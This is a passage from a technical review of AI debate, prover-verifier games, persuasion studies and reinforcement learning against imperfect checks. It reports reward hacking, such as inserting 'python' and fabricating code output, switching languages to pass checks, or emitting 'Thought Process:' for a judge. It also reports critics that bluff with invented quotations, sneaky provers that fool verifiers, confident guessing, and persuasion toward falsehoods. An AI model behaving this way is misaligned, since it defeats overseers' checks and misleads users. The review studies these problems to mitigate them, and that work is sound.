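The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob needs the correct count for every range he is asked about, and no real system could compute the count for large ranges. He may know that a claim is false but be unable to find the false part. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that this happened in actual debates, and researchers call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

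*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. Alice claims that this product is itself prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and neither he nor Alice can find them in a reasonable time with any known method. Bob therefore has to guess which range to dispute and will almost certainly lose. To the judge, this debate looks just like one in which Alice is right. The judge could run the quick test in this case, but other arguments may have no such shortcut.

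*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then point to a wrong step. The paper proves that the debater with the correct answer can always get the larger expected payoff with a limited amount of computation. The drawback is having to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

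Their own protocol tries to keep the debate short. Bob no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.
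5. Alice gains in proportion to the errors whose direction she called correctly, and Bob loses the same amount.

Suppose Alice's claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, but one is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, which makes her claim false, and gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Alice cannot gain by attacking his numbers, because whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, and then his 99% is off by only one percentage point.

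But Bob could say the same about 100 subclaims that are all true. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, so a 1% doubt about each study becomes at most a 4% doubt about the claim. For a chain of 100 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

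Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument can win against any Bob. They also prove that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest Alice can beat her on average, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore sound in general but complete only for stable arguments, so it rejects a true claim if every available argument for it is unstable. The protocol suits questions that depend on many pieces of evidence better than mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

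The guarantee is also far from practical. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where q is the number of subclaims per round, and with ten subclaims this is about a billion. The original preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and joined as authors. The corrected version is from July 2026.

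### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Two debaters that saw the whole picture took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport a pixel's value.

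Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge could not read it. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer. Longer debates did better. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate each other, and their judges were right 84% of the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker models from 48% to 76%.

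These studies also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time under consultancy, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. However, the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes such a consultant scores 50%, even if the same model would have given the right answer 90% of the time when free to choose. Part of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from how the comparison was set up.

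### Judges who can see everything

Debate helps less when the judge can also read the story, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the quotations. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer without a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles whose answers a program can check. One model proposed its own solution, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer.

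The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, though the gain for one pairing halved with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from a fall of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of wrong solutions the judges accepted. If a judge accepts 90% of right solutions, reducing its acceptance of wrong ones from 30% to 21% would make a right solution 4.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, up from 3 times.

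In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked much less after receiving a critique, and summarised it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic has more knowledge than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's claims. However, there were only five pairings, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

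*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested factual claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
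|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

(The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant.)

The human result is weaker than the title suggests. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. By design, about half of the people started with a false belief about the subject, and the debate group's initial score was below the 50% expected from guessing. Had they simply guessed at random the second time, their score would have risen by about half as much on average. Random guessing would also produce 53 or more right answers about 9% of the time. People who spoke to a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the final nine-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance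 in samples this small.

People's confidence was a useful signal of whether their verdicts were right. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, but these made up little more than a quarter of all verdicts.

For the models, new information may matter more than the debate itself. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and many of the facts were probably in the models' training data. Small models also do not seem to gain from discussing an answer among themselves without a separate judge. *SLMJury* (2026) found that no group judged correctness better through such discussion than its strongest member did alone.

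### Debaters that train to win

A debater trained against a judge will learn the judge's weaknesses, so results with untrained debaters may not hold for trained ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones without a critic, but stayed reliable for much longer with one. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when an answer key decided the reward.

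This depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate because the judge mistook length for strength. When the judge could not reason at length, even a critic with a word limit bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver rebut the critic partly corrected this. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

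### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Another approach trains the model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in alternation:

- A small verifier predicts whether a solution is correct.
- A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
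- A sneaky prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's tricks, and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can check. As the models' training went on, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A reader who does not know which prover wrote a solution therefore gains less than the improvement on helpful solutions suggests.

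OpenAI reported that a round of training for clarity improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The system's accuracy did not fall, partly because the translator does not have to solve anything. But the translation must be faithful to the original solution, and the improvement in clarity was a qualitative impression that the paper had not yet tested on people at scale.

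### How easily people believe falsehoods

Debate relies on a judge who is harder to persuade of a false claim than of a true one. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people are such judges. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, AI systems shifted people's views on British policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than champion debaters did. They also raised donations to a charity by 21 pence per person out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

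The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People hardly noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and how strongly the listener felt the speaker had made things up was only 0.05. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared, which fits Kenton and colleagues' experience with word limits.

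These were opinions and donations, which have no correct answers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing factual verdicts. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards then argued for or against the theory. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between these effects could be due to chance. Truth had some advantage in producing large shifts, since 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory and only 7% did when it argued for one. When the standard version of GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, the case for the conspiracy lost about two-thirds of its effect and the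 case against it lost little.

In all these conversations the listener heard only one side, so they test consultancy rather than debate. Costello and colleagues did later add something like an opponent, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to about six points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the researchers had also told people that the first AI had misled them, whereas the judge in a debate has to work out which side is lying.

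### When the truth is easier to defend

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. For a factual dispute, it requires at least that the argument can end at something the judge can check. If one debater denies that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, the debate soon comes down to two dates, which the judge can look up. If the debaters disagree about the time of day when Harrison wrote the album, the judge has no record to check, and the better speaker will win. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin that nobody reveals. A debate about a disputed scientific claim may end with a question about the quality of a study, and the judge might be no better able to answer that question than the original one.

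The honest side must also be able to find the decisive point and convince the judge of it, which it can fail to do even when it knows the truth. Kenton and colleagues tested these abilities separately. Their critic learned to recognise wrong solutions well when it was trained on the true answers. It improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

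Some evidence suggests that the honest side has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, and presents this as support for Irving and colleagues' claim. But the questions were subjective, and a model would have the same advantage when defending a false belief it holds.

Debate has helped judges answer questions about a text they could not read, provided that they could trust the quotations. This shows what the text supports, but the text may be wrong. For facts in general, Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that debate beat consultancy on controversial claims, but Carro and colleagues' human judges ended too close to chance to settle whether debate was better. Carro and colleagues also used debaters that had not been trained to exploit a judge. Kenton and colleagues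 used debaters with such training, but only in mathematics, and expect persuasive falsehoods to be considerably harder for a judge to detect in subjects without clear-cut answers.

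## What happens when models are trained on the check

Kenton and colleagues' solver learned from a judge's verdicts, and the judge became less reliable as training went on. Most training of this kind uses a cheaper check, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests for a program. Developers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
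2. The check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. A common method subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. If the check accepts two of the eight answers, those two get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 each, and the other six get −0.58 each.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive numbers more likely and answers with negative numbers less likely.

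If all eight answers get the same verdict, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Unlike grading existing outputs, training a model on a check changes what the model writes, so the check's error rate can rise even if the check stays the same. Suppose a check's only flaw is that it accepts any answer containing the word "python". If 2% of a model's wrong answers contain the word, the false-acceptance rate is 2%. In training, those answers get the same reward as right ones, so the model may write more of them. If it ends up using the word in every answer, the false-acceptance rate reaches 100%, and passing the check is no longer evidence that an answer is true.

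### Random errors and the noise factor

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of 58 studies, gives a simple model for errors that are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns β on average, the share of right answers that the check accepts, and a wrong answer earns α, the false-acceptance rate. Only the difference between them tells the model which answers to prefer:

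$$J=\beta-\alpha=1-(\text{false-acceptance rate})-(\text{false-rejection rate}).$$

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.05. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.85, which weakens the learning signal by the same proportion, so the same progress takes about 18% more steps.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single pass indicates a right answer, and it can rank checks differently from J. This check has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18. A check that accepts 5% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 50, so its passes are better evidence. But its J is only 0.049, and training with it would be about 17 times slower. The language-model judge in the MATH500 comparison had a J of at most 0.04.

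The factor of 0.85 is exact only if the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation in step 3. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this division, the gap between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model is already right 90% of the time, the errors in the example reduce the gap to about 66% of what it would be with a perfect check.

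The analysis predicts that the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. With a perfect check, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but with any random false rejections it falls only as 1/t. Reducing the remaining errors a hundredfold then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10. The model must also sometimes produce a right answer, because training can only change how likely it is to give answers it already produces.

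Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a model trained with a clean check scored 20.8. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. False acceptances lowered the score more, even though the formula treats the two kinds of error alike.

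Models also respond differently to incorrect rewards in ways that J does not explain. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 it gained from correct ones. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the check was accurate. One possible explanation for that gain is that the test was in the model's training data, since the model could complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text.

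### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect check, which raised two models from about 20% right to about 90%, and then built different errors into it. The percentages in this table, from *Checking the Checkers*, compare with 85.6% for a perfect check:

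| Error in the check | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning |
| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Score stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Score stops rising at 64.3% |
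| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Score collapses to 0.6% |

When the check falsely rejected correct answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused language-detection errors. Both models could then earn rewards for correct answers again.

False acceptances were more harmful because they let the model earn rewards without being right. When it began with "Certainly", the model still usually solved the problem correctly. With "python", it wrote some code and made up the output without running it. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

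Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the behaviour appears before training and whether answers that include it are better or worse than average. Frequent behaviour that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse. When frequent behaviour goes with right answers, the score rises for a while and then stalls. Rare behaviour that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear before it does much harm.

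The false-acceptance rate before training measures neither of these things. Egashira and colleagues modified the check that accepted answers close to the right one so that it accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The modified check accepted fewer wrong answers before training, but the models trained on it did worse, probably because the rewards pushed their answers in one direction. The tolerance that Xin found is also systematic, since it accepts every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upwards, but it is far narrower than the ranges in this experiment, and a model has to be almost right to benefit from it.

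Using a perfect check every tenth step largely prevented the early stall, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

These were artificial errors in simple sums, but models also learn to exploit errors in real judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run with a language-model judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

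### Imperfect tests for programs

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reached a more optimistic conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026). They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the answer groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within a point of the score without errors, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The 95% interval for the 20% result runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than a point.

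Reversing a whole group is a mild error because it changes the sign of every number in step 3 but keeps their relative sizes. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the original. Reversing individual answers mixes up the comparison within a group, and reversing 10% of answers did more damage than reversing 10% of groups. Plesner and colleagues also tried real judges. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. They ran each judge only once, but the result fits Egashira and colleagues' findings better than the paper's title.

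*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on naturally occurring grading errors. Each Python task came with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. One set of models trained on those tests and another on about a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the models trained on the weak tests had earned 8.37 points more reward than the others but scored only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on that loss.

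In the main model's runs, 2,821 programs were rewarded for passing the weak tests but failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all of them under written rules and confirmed that 1,342, or 48%, were wrong. The rest included acceptable programs that failed because of faulty extra tests or time limits. If Zhang had counted every program that failed the extra tests as wrong, the total would have been about twice as high.

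Zhang concludes that training selected for errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewarded programs that were incorrect did not grow during training. The lack of growth is the stronger evidence, because the words "Certainly" and "python" also appeared in outputs before training, and rewarding them still changed the models drastically.

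The two studies' results probably differ because "python" worked on every problem, while a gap in one task's tests rewards a particular wrong program for that task, so Zhang's models had no general trick to learn. A larger model or a longer run might find one. Zhang labels this part of the study exploratory, and it covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Learning only from rejections

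*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposed in November to trust only rejections, because a failed test proves that a program is wrong (if the test is right), but a passed test proves little. The method makes rejected answers less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabelled. It weights each group of answers by the share that passed, and ignores groups in which none did, because the model then has nothing better to move towards.

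| Check, on answers by Qwen3-4B | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Constraint checks, logic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Model looking for its own errors, olympiad mathematics | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

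Averaged over five benchmarks, models trained with the method got at least one of 16 answers right on 52.9% of problems, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training. The gain for a larger model was similar, although ordinary training did slightly better on olympiad mathematics. This measure counts a problem as solved even when 15 of the 16 answers are wrong, so it is a poor guide to how far a user can trust a single answer.

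The method also cannot remove wrong answers that the check accepts. The figures for CodeContests imply that about 25% of the model's answers were right at first. If the model withheld the answers it rejected, about 79% of the rest would be right. For olympiad mathematics, the same step would raise the share of right answers only from about 51% to 54%, because the model rejected few of its own errors.

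### From code to proofs and facts

Most of this evidence comes from code and arithmetic, and 44 of the 46 training studies in *Checking the Checkers* used a Qwen model. Plesner and colleagues ran only one experiment outside programming. It used multiple-choice science questions, and training with 30% of groups reversed gave nearly the same score as training without errors.

The outlook is better for formal proofs than for code. If people write the formal statement in advance and close the known loopholes in Lean evaluation, a wrong proof should almost never earn a reward. The risk is greater when a model also translates the claim into a formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that takes a model's most common answer to a mathematics problem, translates it into Lean and tries to prove it. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but models trained this way did about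 as well as models trained on the true answers. In one case, the average scores over nine benchmarks were 35.4 for the former and 35.6 for the latter.

Written proofs are closer to the "Thought Process:" case because a language model has to judge them. In one study, a model was trained against a judge that scored individual reasoning steps. It lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased, so much of the gain had come from wording.

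A checker that searches the web will make systematic errors on factual claims, accepting mistakes that many pages copy and rejecting true claims about obscure subjects. The closest evidence on how such errors affect training comes from medical answers that a weak judge scored against lists of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Zhang's reassuring result depended on errors specific to each task, so it is a poor guide to judges that make the same mistake on many questions.

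### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Even a perfect check can reward bad behaviour if the scoring rule is wrong. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this rule, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing would score 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" would score zero.

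Kalai and colleagues compare an honest model A with a model B that knows the same things but guesses whenever it is unsure. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. A declines the other 40, while B guesses and gets 4 right. A scores 60 and B scores 64, although B has made 36 false claims. They argue that extra tests for false claims will not solve this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so those benchmarks need new scoring rules.

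One such rule subtracts a penalty k for each wrong answer and gives 0 for declining. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering if

$$p-(1-p)k>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Confidence above which answering pays (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of model A | Score of model B |
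|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |

This is Chow's rule in another form, since declining scores 1 point lower than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1/(1 − t) points lower. The rule works only if the model is given t and its confidence estimates are accurate. If t is 75%, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being right but is right only 60% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

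Errors in the check also move the threshold. The model earns the point if the check accepts its answer, so answering pays only if

$$p>\frac{t-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}.$$

If the check accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, an intended confidence threshold of 75% for answering becomes 82%. An intended threshold of 90% becomes 100%, so the model gains nothing by answering even when it is certain. High penalties for wrong answers therefore work only if the check rarely rejects right ones.

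Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a related rule in training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, two months before Kalai and colleagues' paper. Their models state a confidence q with each answer, and the reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². Because the Brier score is proper, the average reward is highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and that maximum is p². A guess can still earn a little on average, but the model has to report low confidence in it. Damani and colleagues report that this rule improved both accuracy and calibration, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often made calibration worse.

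Their experiment supports the claim that the scoring rule matters, but does not test a fixed penalty for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the argument about guessing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that false claims are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

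### Drift towards claims that pass

In a long answer, the model also chooses which claims to include. If the reward is the share of claims that a source supports, the safest choice is to state one well-documented fact and stop. Giving a point for each accepted claim and subtracting t/(1 − t) for each rejected one removes this incentive, because adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being accepted is above t.

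But a claim's chance of passing differs from its chance of being true. SAFE, the web-search checker, accepted only 41% of the supported sentences in research reports. With t at 50%, a model that couldn't predict which true sentences would pass would do best to leave them all out. Fewer of its claims would then fail the check, but its answers would tell the reader less. The studies by Egashira, Plesner, Zhang and Damani and their colleagues measured whether answers were right or well calibrated, not how informative they were, so they do not show whether models actually start leaving out true sentences.

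*Checking the Checkers* also reports cases where models did move towards what a check covers. On logic tasks that asked for a general rule, the check tested only how the rule classified examples. One model listed the classifications without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In the medical study, training with the strong judge made answers meet more of the listed criteria, but judges that compared whole answers without the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. Those judges were also language models, so their preference is only weak evidence that the answers got worse.

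Training can also damage abilities the check does not cover. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on mathematics with a noisy check and no correction for the noise, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Even an accurate check may have this effect. Damani and colleagues report that right-or-wrong rewards often make models answer wrongly more often in subjects outside their training.

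Zhang found a small gain outside the training tasks, 1.6 to 1.7 points on a separate set of programming problems, but a program can check those too. A developer can estimate whether a gain extends to claims that no check covers by leaving some checkable subjects out of training, then testing the model on them. Damani and colleagues' finding about other subjects is a reason to do this before relying on a trained model's unchecked claims.
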